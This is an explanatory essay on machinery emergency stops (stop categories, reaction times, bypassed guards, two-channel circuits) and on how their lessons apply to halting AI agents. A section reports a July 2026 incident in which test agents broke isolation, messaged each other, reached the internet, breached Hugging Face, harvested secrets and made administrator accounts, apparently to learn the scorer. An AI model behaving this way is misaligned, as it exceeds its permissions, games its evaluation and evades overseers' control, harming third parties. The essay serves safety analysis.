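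The oversight draft places the reaction timeframe under risk management, which suggests that each provider would work out its own. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard that would presumably guide this work, was still a draft in May. About one of the oversight draft's 29 pages covers the safe state. The draft is meant for all sectors, with extra rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In machinery terms, it resembles a type B standard. A time limit that suited a hiring tool could be far too long for a system controlling a power grid, so sector standards, like the type C standards for machinery, would probably have to set the exact figures.

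The schedule leaves little room for delay. The related draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, was due on 12 February 2025 but went out for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN plans to publish the final version on 30 May 2027, a year after the comment stage began. For EN 18286, citation came at least eleven weeks after publication. If the oversight standard moves at the same pace from August 2026, the Commission would cite it in late October 2027, less than six weeks before the first stop duties start on 2 December. Providers would have to design their stops from the draft, at the risk that the final version would differ substantially.

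EN 418 also appeared three years after the law it supported, so a late standard can still work. But EN 418 described a device that factories already used, while the AI committee has to define a safe state for many kinds of software.

The oversight standard will not cover general-purpose models, which fall outside Article 14. Their providers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. IBF Solutions describes the code as a way for providers to show that they comply with their separate duties under the Act.

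## Emergency stops as a backup, and how often they prevent injury

ISO 13850 does not allow a designer to use an emergency stop in place of a guard. A manufacturer that leaves a conveyor's drum exposed and mounts a stop button beside it breaks the standard, even if the button works well. Someone has to press the button, and that person may be too slow or already trapped.

### The order of protective measures

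ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, puts protective measures in the same order as the Machinery Regulation: safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. On the parcel conveyor, designers might first slow the belt or put the drum where nobody can reach it. The mesh cover comes next, along with protective devices such as a light curtain, which stops the belt when a hand breaks one of its beams.

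Design alone rarely removes every hazard from a machine. IRSST, a Quebec institute for research on occupational safety, points out that machines use energy to transform materials, which often makes it hard to remove the danger at its source. For example, a conveyor needs a moving belt to carry parcels, and the moving belt is itself a hazard.

Under ISO 12100, the emergency stop is a complementary protective measure, which means it adds to safe design and guarding. The same group includes ways to free trapped people and to cut a machine off from its energy supply.

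Clause 4.1.2 of the 1996 edition of ISO 13850 forbids designers to use the emergency stop as a substitute for safeguarding. They should treat it as a backup, for example for when another measure fails. The 2015 edition keeps the ban but replaces the term "backup measure" with "complementary protective measure". The emergency stop also must not weaken other safeguards. For instance, pressing the button must not switch off the fire suppression or block the mechanism that releases a trapped person.

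### Noticing, deciding and reaching

Unlike a mesh cover, which protects people even when they are not paying attention, an emergency stop does nothing until someone acts. The diagram of the emergency stop function in the 1996 edition begins with a person becoming aware that a stop is necessary.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the delay into three parts:

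total time = time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the button

A robot arm 30 centimetres from someone's face, approaching at 25 centimetres per second, reaches them in 1.2 seconds. To prevent contact, the person must press the emergency stop sooner than that, because the arm also needs time to stop. They may also see the movement and wrongly judge it harmless, so the model adds the probability of a late response to the probability of a wrong decision.

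The time to reach the button is the easiest part to calculate. Fitts' law, a standard formula for hand movements, gives it as *k* log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5), where *D* is the distance to the button, *S* is the button's size and *k* is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. For a button 4 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres away, the logarithm is 3, so the reach takes 0.21 to 0.36 seconds. Doubling the distance adds about a tenth of a second. The formula does not cover walking to the button.

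For the decision, Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes how people should act on uncertain evidence. The operator sees an odd movement and has to judge how much better it fits a dangerous fault than normal running. In the theory's usual form, the operator should press once that ratio exceeds

*β* = *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*

where *p* is the share of such movements that are dangerous and *g* compares the stakes of the decision when the movement is safe with the stakes when it is dangerous. Suppose one odd movement in a hundred is dangerous and a missed danger matters a hundred times as much as a needless stop. Then *β* is about 1, and the operator should press as soon as danger explains the movement as well as normal running does. If managers make a needless stop ten times as costly, *β* rises to about 10 and the operator waits for much stronger evidence. Helander and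 colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can push this threshold too high.

### How fast people press

Helander and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment from 1984 in which Sugimoto and colleagues asked people to raise a robot arm by pressing a button, but the arm moved towards them instead. People took 0.53 seconds on average to hit the stop, but a safety limit has to allow for slower responses. A response two standard deviations slower than average took 1.42 seconds, during which an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second travels 19.8 centimetres. People who program robots may have their faces 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm, so this speed leaves them just enough room. American and international standards at the time set the limit at 25 centimetres per second, which Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary". At that speed, the arm would travel 35.5 centimetres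 and hit the programmer.

They also ran a small experiment in which nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button when it overshot its target. The average reaction time fell from about 0.4 seconds at 15 centimetres per second to 0.25 seconds at 45, because the men noticed the faster movement sooner. The arm still travelled further past the target at the higher speed, 10.9 centimetres compared with 6.

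*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) measured only how long the hand took to press the button. Twelve men held a mock-up of the portable control box that robot programmers use, and each pressed its emergency stop 60 times, with the button in ten positions and two sizes. Average times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds. Men pressed a one-inch-wide button about 7% faster than a half-inch one, and buttons on the front of the box were the fastest to press.

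The hand movement is perhaps a quarter as long as the 0.53-second delay in the Japanese experiment. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed, but it suggests that a better button can save only a little time. Most of the delay probably comes from noticing the danger and deciding to act.

Real workers are likely to be slower than these volunteers. Collins told his participants that the robot malfunctioned often, let them practise twenty stops and stood them behind a plywood barrier with nothing else to do. Helander's participants also practised first. In a factory, workers often fail to notice what is going wrong. *Degraded situation awareness in a robotic workspace* draws on reports of 45 industrial accidents involving robots and links most of the lapses in awareness to perception, the stage at which a person takes in what is happening.

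On the parcel conveyor, a belt moving at 1 metre per second carries a hand 20 centimetres from the drum into it in 0.2 seconds. That is shorter than the average response time in either experiment that timed the whole reaction, so the button cannot prevent the contact. If a colleague takes 0.53 seconds to react, the belt moves 53 centimetres before the electrical parts and the brake begin to respond. Pressing the button may still keep the belt from pulling in the rest of the arm, but a mesh cover would have kept the hand out.

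The victim may also be unable to press the emergency stop. Machine Design's *Don’t make these conveyor-safety mistakes, Part 1 of 3* (2010) describes a worker who was replacing a grease fitting when a supervisor restarted the conveyor. The tail pulley caught both of the worker's hands, and he suffocated. Only another person could have used an emergency stop. Locking off the power before the work began would have protected him without anyone having to react. The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 notes that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

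An emergency stop is more useful when an earlier measure gives people time to use it. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* applies this to programming and troubleshooting, reasoning that if the robot moves slowly, the worker has time to reach the stop before the arm can trap them against a fixed object. Much of the protection therefore comes from the speed limit, which the button depends on to be pressed in time.

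### What accident files contain

Studies of serious accidents mainly show the need for the safety measures that should come before the emergency stop. *Practices and needs of machinery designers and manufacturers in safety of machinery* (Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues, 2021) summarises an earlier study of 106 machine accidents in Quebec that killed 75 people and seriously injured 31. Easy access to moving parts was among the causes.

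Many accidents happen outside normal production. Collins cites a Japanese survey in which a third of robot injuries involved programming. The French safety institute INRS studied 54 accidents on automated systems in 1989 and found that only 16% happened during normal production. Most of the others followed a malfunction or happened during adjustment, maintenance or monitoring. For these tasks, a person often has to go past the guard and work close to the hazard, perhaps out of reach of the stop button on the operator's panel.

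Dei Svaldi and Charpentier (2004), in *Une étude des accidents en automatisme*, studied a larger sample of 457 automation accidents from EPICEA, INRS's accident database. In one, a 22-year-old was cleaning a turntable when a chain caught his cloth. As he tried to free the cloth, his arm crossed a light beam that started the machine, and the chain dragged in his fingers. In another, a maintenance mechanic was stepping between two stationary trolleys when the line restarted and crushed him. Neither man expected the movement, so an emergency stop within reach might not have helped in time. About a fifth of the accidents involved people with less than three months in their jobs, and newcomers may also be less likely to know where the nearest button is.

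These files cannot show how often emergency stops succeed. EPICEA held 17,643 cases in 2002, but investigators enter only fatal, serious or otherwise significant accidents. Dei Svaldi and Charpentier warn that the database is not a statistical one. If a colleague stops the belt in time and only the worker's sleeve is torn, there may be no injury to report.

Suppose that workers press the emergency stop button in 100 real emergencies. In 80 of them nobody is hurt, in 15 someone has a minor injury, and in 5 someone loses a hand. An analyst who relied on a file of serious accidents would see only the last 5 and wrongly conclude that the button had failed every time.

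### Whether a stop was present, pressed or effective

One measure of whether emergency stops work is the share of machines that have one, which inspectors can easily check. Since the law requires a stop on most machines, a high share would be some evidence of compliance but little evidence that stops prevent injuries.

It is harder to establish whether anyone pressed the stop. A modern controller can log each press, but if workers also use the emergency stop to clear a jam or end a shift, the log will include many presses unrelated to danger. Investigators can ask witnesses after a serious accident, but not after an unreported incident.

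To find out whether pressing the stop reduced an injury, an investigator has to estimate what would have happened without it. A belt that caught a worker's sleeve might have pulled in the whole arm, or it might have jammed a moment later. Comparing machines with and without emergency stops would not answer the question, because the law has made machines without them unusual. Those that remain are likely to be older or exempt, and to differ in other ways that affect safety.

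There seems to be no good estimate of how many injuries emergency stops prevent. Investigation reports from Britain's Health and Safety Executive or the American research agency NIOSH might show how often someone pressed a stop before a death, but they would miss most cases where a stop prevented an injury. A more useful study would log every press on a large number of machines and interview the workers, hurt or not, within a day or so.

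The case for emergency stops therefore rests on how they work. Stopping a belt sooner must sometimes save part of an arm, and a button costs little compared with the injury. This is a good reason to fit one, but it doesn't show what share of accidents emergency stops prevent. Citing them as proof that stop mandates save lives would require that figure, which nobody appears to have.

### Safeguards that workers bypass

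A backup matters most when the main safeguard is missing, and workers in German factories often disable it themselves. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied this practice in metalworking (*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006) for HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers that later became part of DGUV. They collected 940 general questionnaires, about two-thirds from inspectors and safety specialists, and examined 202 bypassed machines in detail.

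Respondents in the full report, available on the DGUV website, estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. They attributed nearly a quarter of all workplace accidents to bypassing. These are informed guesses, since the insurers' accident statistics had no code for bypassing. The companies' safety specialists gave a lower estimate of bypassed devices, just under a third.

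In the detailed cases, workers bypassed safeguards to work faster or to see what the machine was doing, which the guard often prevented. A typical bypass took about 12 minutes and needed no special tool. Of the machines with a safeguard bypassed for automatic running or setup, 30% to 40% offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard in place. On a scale from 1 to 6, the inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.23 and the operators at 2.53. Accidents or near accidents had happened on about a fifth of the machines, though not always because of the bypass.

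About half of these machines carried the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. This shows that a machine can come with the required guard and still be so awkward to use that workers remove it. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied a way to bypass the safeguard, such as a key or a code. The sample contained only bypassed machines, so it cannot show whether the law made bypassing less common.

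*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a newer survey from DGUV, found a similar problem across more industries. DGUV's research institute, IFA, questioned 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where they do so permanently. A quarter of the respondents knew of a resulting accident. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere, though those companies may also be careless in other ways.

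The fall from 37% to 27% does not show that bypassing declined, because the first survey counted devices in metalworking and the second counted machines in many industries. In the second survey, the figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. IFA still describes the 2006 study as the only systematic study of bypassing. EUROGIP's *Germany* reports about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed safeguards, but that number must also be based on estimates if accident statistics still do not record bypassing.

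Both surveys asked about guards and protective devices, so they do not show how often workers disable emergency stops. They do suggest how often workers may have to rely on an emergency stop in place of the main safeguard. Conditions for using the stop are then worse, because a worker who has removed a guard is usually closer to the moving parts and has less time to react.

### The backup rule applied to AI

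The order of measures fits an AI agent fairly well. Suppose a company uses an agent to check invoices. The safest design gives the agent no means of sending money. If it has to send money, a separate program can act as a guard by holding any payment above €500 until a person approves it. The company can also give staff instructions that list the kinds of invoice the agent handles badly. A way to halt the agent is a backup to these measures.

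The design step also includes decisions about the model's abilities. A provider might train a general-purpose model to refuse requests to break into computers, or offer a version with strong hacking skills only to customers it has vetted. Either measure reduces the danger before anyone has to notice a problem.

The EU AI Act follows a similar order for high-risk systems. Under Article 9, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot eliminate and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The Act's stop button supplements these duties. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, is mainly about the ability to stop, and being able to stop an agent does not determine which passwords or tools it should have. Without separate limits on access and capability, a law of this kind would make the stop the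 main safeguard, which ISO 13850 does not allow for machinery such as conveyors.

Human reaction times make this a poor arrangement, especially for an AI agent, which staff can't see and hear the way an operator can a conveyor belt. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds, and the provider's staff need ten minutes to notice something odd in the records and five more to decide what to do. The agent will complete 450 actions before anyone gives the stop command.

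Software that monitors the agent could respond much faster, for example by halting it as soon as it opens a forbidden file. But in machinery terms this software is a protective device, like the light curtain, because it needs no human decision. Legislators who want a stop within seconds should require such monitoring separately, because a button that a person must press will not provide it.

Suspending one account over a false alarm does much less harm than taking the whole model offline. This lowers *β* and lets staff act on a suspicion.

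Limits on access can fail the way guards do. If an agent has to ask permission for every harmless step, its users will probably be tempted to approve everything or switch the requests off. If the approved tools cannot do a legitimate job, someone may give the agent an administrator's password. The German cases suggest a provider should watch people doing the work before deciding what to block, and should leave them a safe way to do it.

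Supporters of stop mandates can rightly reply that prior limits will sometimes fail, and that a backup is valuable when they do. Suppose that limits prevent 99 of every 100 harmful runs, and that a stop prevents the harm in half of the runs it is used on. The stop alone would let through one harmful run in two, the limits alone one in 100, and the two together one in 200. The backup therefore halves the harm that remains after the limits, although the limits prevent most of the harm.

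The reply is stronger for general-purpose models than for conveyors. A conveyor's designer can list most of the ways a belt might injure someone, but this is harder for a model's developer because customers keep connecting the model to new tools. An emergency stop can work even if its designer didn't predict the particular harm, and the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 includes an "unexpected hazardous event" among the situations the stop is meant for.

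How much a backup stop helps depends on how quickly the harm happens. A stop that takes an hour can still protect a bank's later loan applicants, but it is nearly useless against an agent that can publish a stolen customer database in a few seconds. The calculation above also assumes that the limits and the stop fail independently. But an agent that has obtained an administrator's password to get past its limits may also be able to interfere with the stop.

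Legislators could copy the rule in clause 4.1.2 almost word for word. A provider would have to show that its limits on access and capability were adequate without counting the stop. An assessor would then begin by asking how much damage the system could do if nobody stopped it.

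## Cutting a machine's power and ending distributed software

An emergency stop has to bring a machine to rest without causing a new injury. On some machines, cutting the power at once is more dangerous than braking under power first, because the motors also brake and hold loads. A company stopping an AI model faces a similar choice among several methods, each of which leaves something running.

### The three stop categories

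IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Its European edition is CENELEC's *EN 60204-1* (2018). The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

| Category | What happens to the motor's power | Allowed for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Yes |
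| 1 | Stays on while the motor brakes, then goes off | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on during and after braking | No |

According to the *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, in a category 1 stop the robot's motors brake the arm and the controller removes their power after about one second.

ISO limited emergency stops to categories 0 and 1 in the 1996 edition of ISO 13850. Both end by removing power from the actuators, the parts that produce movement, such as motors. A stopped motor that still has power might restart if the control system sends one wrong signal, which would endanger a worker reaching into a stopped conveyor. *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode, such as from production to set-up.

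Removing power from the actuators does not require switching off the whole machine. ISO's examples include declutching, where the engine may keep turning but no longer drives the moving parts, and blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic ram.

### Safe torque off

Many modern motors run through a drive, an electronic unit that powers the motor by switching current on and off very rapidly. A function called "safe torque off" blocks this switching, so the motor can produce no turning force, although the drive stays connected to the electricity supply. A contactor instead disconnects the supply.

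SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches safe torque off to category 0 and safe stop 1 to category 1. In the timed version of safe stop 1, the drive brakes the motor and safe torque off follows after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has stopped. The fixed delay matters because the drive that is supposed to brake the motor may have failed.

With safe torque off, the machine can restart sooner because its electronics stay powered. But the drive and the motor's terminals may still carry a dangerous voltage, so an electrician cannot rely on safe torque off to make the wiring safe to touch. Leuze's *E-Stop* distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends dangerous movement, from emergency switching-off, which ends the flow of energy, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

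### When losing power makes things worse

Eaton explains that in a category 0 stop, the motor comes to rest in an uncontrolled manner. Suppose a heavy drum is turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute. It would take 75 seconds to stop if friction alone slowed it by 20 revolutions per minute every second, but only 3 seconds if the drive slowed it by 500. Cutting the power at once prevents the drive from braking, so anyone caught in the drum would be much better off with a category 1 stop, which brakes the drum before cutting the power.

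A held weight is even more dangerous. Leuze gives the example of a vertical axis with no brake, which can drop under gravity even after someone has safely shut off its compressed air. An electric hoist has the same problem if only its motor holds the load. Once the power is cut, the load falls a metre in less than half a second.

Adding a brake that a spring closes when the power fails solves most of this, but the load can still fall before the brake grips. If the motor loses power 0.1 seconds before the brake grips, the load drops about 5 centimetres and is moving at about 1 metre per second when the brake catches it. In a category 1 stop, the motor can hold the load still until the brake has closed.

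### How far a machine travels before it stops

Suppose a carriage is moving along a rail at 2 metres per second when someone notices it is about to hit a colleague. The person's reaction and the control system's response together take 1.1 seconds. The carriage then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds, averaging 1 metre per second.

distance before braking = 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 metres

distance while braking = ½ × 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 metres

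The carriage travels 2.6 metres in total, 85% of it before the brake acts. A brake that worked twice as fast would save 20 centimetres, while halving the delay would save 1.1 metres. The stop category still matters, because the carriage would travel 4.2 metres if a category 0 stop left it to coast evenly to rest over 2 seconds.

The delay is longer if the person first has to reach a button. Leuze cites a standard for packaging machines under which the nearest button should be no more than 5 metres' walk away. For straight conveyor lines longer than 80 metres, a draft standard allowed up to 20 metres. Someone running at 4 metres per second needs 5 seconds to cover that distance, which is much longer than any likely braking time. A pull cord along the belt removes most of that distance.

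### Linked machines and stop zones

A stop must also halt linked machines if their continued operation would be dangerous. According to NIST's guide, this applies to ordinary stop controls as well as the emergency stop.

Leuze describes how to wire such an installation. Each machine sends a signal to a central controller, and the signal drops to zero when someone presses any of that machine's emergency stop buttons. The controller then passes the stop to the other machines that the designer has assigned to that signal. Each machine therefore needs an output for its own stop signal and an input for stops triggered elsewhere.

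Stopping everything can also be harmful. If a parcel line includes a gluing station with a fan that removes fumes, the fan should keep running when the belt stops. The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 allows for this through its "span of control", or stop zone. By default a button stops the whole machine. A designer may use smaller zones where, for example, stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or interrupt production unnecessarily. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a maker of emergency stop switches, quotes the conditions:

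- The zones must have clear boundaries, and a person standing at a button must be able to tell which zone it stops.
- People must readily associate each button with the hazard it is there for.
- Stopping one zone must not increase the risk in any zone, or prevent someone from stopping another.
- The machine's instructions must explain the zones.

In a depot, the designer might put the sorting belts in one zone and a crate-stacking robot in another. That works only if the robot can safely keep stacking while the belts are stopped. The designer also has to label the buttons, and Leuze complains that the standard does not clearly define what the labels should look like.

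Providers of AI models could similarly divide their services by customer account, model or type of task. The conditions on clear boundaries would be useful here, because someone who suspends an account in an emergency should already know whether this also ends the agent's scheduled jobs.

### What "stop" can mean for a model

A company that wants to stop a hosted model has at least five options.

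| Action | What it halts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End a process | One agent's run | Other runs, queued jobs, programs the agent has started elsewhere |
| Block requests | New output from the model, for one account or for everyone | Requests already in progress, and agents that can switch to another model |
| Revoke credentials | Access through particular passwords or keys | Sessions already open, and access through other keys |
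| Shut down servers | Everything running on them | Copies in other data centres, and stored jobs that restart with the servers |
| Delete copies of the weights | Future use of those copies | Copies already loaded into memory, backups, and copies other people hold |

Queued tasks are easy to overlook. A queue stores tasks until a server is free to work on them. If an operator ends a process halfway through a task, many queue systems treat this as a server crash and give the task to another server, so the operator has to cancel the task as well as end the process. Similarly, deleting the weights file doesn't stop a model that is already running, because the model uses the copy in its chips' memory and no longer needs the file.

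None of the five reverses what an agent has already done. If the agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, the stranger still has the list even after the company deletes every copy of the model.

The machine rules suggest starting with an agent's access to tools and accounts, its nearest equivalent to an actuator, because the model's calculations cannot change anything outside the data centre without that access. Revoking it resembles declutching, since the model may go on producing text but nothing carries out its instructions. A European Commission guide to the 2006 Directive lists three ways to control a machine's hazardous functions when its control system develops a fault: stopping the function, removing its power or preventing its hazardous action. For an agent, preventing the action will often be quickest, provided one gateway handles all its tool calls.

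Pausing an agent but leaving its passwords in place is more like a category 2 stop. It suits routine changes, such as giving the agent new instructions or a narrower set of tools. In an emergency, though, the agent can carry on as soon as a person or another program resumes it.

Ending a process immediately can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments to a new database and has deleted 400 from the old one but not yet written them to the new one. If the operator kills the process then, those appointments may be lost. A software version of category 1 would finish or undo the current step, then end the process and revoke its access. A program outside the model should control this shutdown and enforce a fixed time limit, because an agent that is causing harm could use the extra time to cause more. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers, already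 sets such a limit. By default, it signals a process to close and ends it by force if it is still running 30 seconds later.

### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how long these steps can take. The OpenAI agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software weaknesses. They ran on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

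METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but their remit didn't include the company's response. The times below therefore come from OpenAI's own technical report and are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
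| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises the alert that leads to the shutdown |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test from starting again |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the research model's whole family, and OpenAI locks the weights |
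| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The alert of 19 July came eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet. Staff began ending the runs five hours and 34 minutes later, so noticing the problem took about fifty times as long as starting the shutdown. As with the carriage on its rail, most of the damage happened before anyone intervened.

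This comparison depends on what counts as a stop. If a stop means that no version of the research model is still in use, OpenAI took ten days from the alert to achieve one, almost as long as it had taken to notice.

Part of the failure described as "noticing" was a mistaken decision. On 27 June staff investigated the alert, traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were passing messages, but advised that the test could continue. An internal team had already seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Better detection alone would not have fixed this. The test served no customers, so fear of interrupting a public service does not explain the decision.

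Software can also do a lot in five and a half hours. After the alert on 19 July, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs, the agents solved the exercise they had been working on.

By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. METR found that many of the runs had ended early on 12 July but could not establish why. The deliberate stop that mattered most to Hugging Face was therefore its own removal of access, which did not require finding the model or its servers. But the agents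 had already downloaded four private code repositories, and no later shutdown could undo that.

Ending a run did not always end its effects. One agent had placed a script on Hugging Face's servers, and the script checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had ended only that agent's run, the script could have kept checking, and another agent might have sent it commands. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier runs had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. A stop zone limited to the research model would not have covered these agents.

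OpenAI's responders therefore had to do much more than end processes. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected servers. OpenAI kept the research model's weights in restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Unlike deletion, keeping a locked copy lets investigators continue to study how the model behaves.

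The messages also created a kind of linked installation that nobody had designed, so it had no planned common stop. Incident response leaders did not grasp the messages' importance when they dealt with the compromised service on 5 and 6 July. A provider cannot list every such link in advance, so its widest stop zone should cover everything that shares a service, including runs that are supposed to be separate.

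When it published its report in August, OpenAI was still building tools to find and halt test runs across the company by workload, agent or task, which would in effect be stop zones. The company has also changed how it decides when to pause activity. Its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff who receive an urgent alert cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

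Under that rule, the alert of 27 June might well have led to a pause. An hour would also have been fast enough to interrupt much of the attack, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate knowing what the agents had done, and METR did not check it.

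The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order to stop. On 23 July OpenAI could have given that confirmation in good faith and been wrong, because it missed one version until 29 July. A company can only reliably confirm that a model has stopped if it already keeps a complete list of the copies and where they run.

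## Keeping the stop independent of the control system

A conveyor's control system starts the belt and sets its speed. If the emergency stop worked only by sending that system an instruction, a single fault could keep the belt running and disable the stop button. Machinery rules therefore require the stop to override every other command and to work even when the control system fails.

### Priority and separation

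While an emergency stop is active, no start command may take effect on anything it has stopped, according to the 2015 edition of ISO 13850. If the depot's sorting program sends the belt a start signal whenever a parcel arrives, those signals must not restart the belt while a worker is freeing a colleague's sleeve.

The EU Machinery Regulation also gives the emergency stop priority over operating modes. Selecting a cleaning mode, for example, overrides every other mode but not the emergency stop. On a machine with several control positions, using one must lock out the others except for their stop controls, so anyone at a control position can stop the machine.

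A programmer could give stop commands priority with a line of code that ignores start signals after a stop, but that code would not work if the program froze. The Regulation therefore also requires that faults in the control system and errors in its logic do not lead to hazardous situations, and that nothing prevents the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Control Design's *Why your e-stop button logic can be a liability* describes the usual solution. An ordinary stop button sends a command to the software, whereas an emergency stop physically removes power from the hardware. A contactor disconnects the motor, which then stops even if the program has frozen.

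The control system should still receive a signal that the stop has operated, because otherwise it may treat the sudden loss of power as a fault somewhere else. This signal is compatible with independence, which requires only that the control system be unable to affect the stop.

The simplest independent stop is the machine's main switch, which needs no relay or controller. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) accepts a suitable main switch as an emergency stop if it is red and the operator can easily reach it, but only as an exception, and recommends the normal button wherever possible. A main switch also cuts power to everything, including any magnet or motor holding a load.

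### A two-channel circuit

Older emergency stops often used an ordinary push button that cut the power to a single master relay. Control Design lists ways this could fail, such as a contact block falling off the button or the relay sticking closed. A two-channel circuit gives the stop command two routes to the motor, so one such failure on either route does not disable the stop.

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the German institute IFA, give worked examples. They follow the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems. A course text by Lundteigen at the Norwegian university NTNU lists a newer edition from 2023. On the parcel conveyor, the design would work like this:

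1. The button has two contacts, one for each channel. Pressing it forces both apart through rigid parts, even if one has welded shut.
2. Each contact carries its own current to a monitoring relay, also called a safety module, which compares the two channels.
3. If either current stops, the module releases two contactors. They sit in series between the electricity supply and the motor, so either one can disconnect it.
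4. Each contactor has a small feedback contact, mechanically linked to its main contacts. The module allows a new start only if the feedback shows that both contactors have opened.

The belt can run only while current flows through both channels. Engineers call this the principle of de-energisation, because removing the signal produces the safe state. A button that stopped the belt by switching a current on would be much less reliable, since nobody would notice a broken wire until the button failed.

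### Three single faults

Suppose a forklift tears out a wire in one channel. The current in that channel stops, and the module releases both contactors even though nobody has pressed the button. The depot loses working time until an electrician repairs the wire, but nobody is hurt.

Now suppose a crate crushes a cable and joins the two wires on either side of one contact. Current can bypass that contact, so pressing the button no longer opens the first channel. It still opens the second, so the module releases both contactors. The module also detects that only one channel opened and blocks a restart. Designers can reduce the chance of such a short circuit by fixing cables in place and protecting them from damage.

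A contactor's main contacts can also weld together, keeping it closed when the module releases it. The other contactor still opens, so the motor stops. The welded contactor's feedback contact cannot return to its normal position, so the module blocks the next start.

Hauke and colleagues also describe an alternative with one contactor and a circuit breaker further up the supply. If the contactor fails to open, a monitoring device trips the breaker. This takes longer than opening a second contactor, so the designer has to allow for the extra delay.

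In all these cases the machine stops, but the fault may not be detected immediately. In one of Hauke and colleagues' examples, staff restart the machine about twice a month, and each start checks the contactors. The contacts inside an emergency stop button are checked only when someone presses it, so the company must make sure someone does at least once a year. A short circuit across one contact could therefore go unnoticed for months, and if a second one occurred in the other channel during that time, the button would no longer work.

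Connecting several buttons in series can also hide a fault. If someone presses a button with a short-circuited contact and a working button at the same time, both channels open and the module may register a normal stop. Hauke and colleagues assume in their example that nobody presses two buttons at once.

### A cause that defeats both channels

The two channels begin at the same button. Its contacts sit in a block attached behind the panel, out of operators' sight. Drives & Controls' *A low-cost cure for e-stop flaw* warns that this block can separate from the button, for example after damage during maintenance. If both channels' contacts are in the detached block, pressing the button doesn't move them. Current keeps flowing in both channels, and the module cannot distinguish this from normal running. The second contactor doesn't help, because neither contactor receives the command to open.

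To fix this, Rockwell Automation added a contact that stays closed only while the block is properly attached. If the block comes off, the contact opens and interrupts the circuit, so the broken wire principle now covers this fault too. The improved block had a UK list price of £3.80.

Engineers call this a common cause failure. Let *p* be the chance that one channel has failed when someone needs the stop, and *β* the share of those failures that affect both channels at once. In simplified form, the chance that both have failed is

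*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

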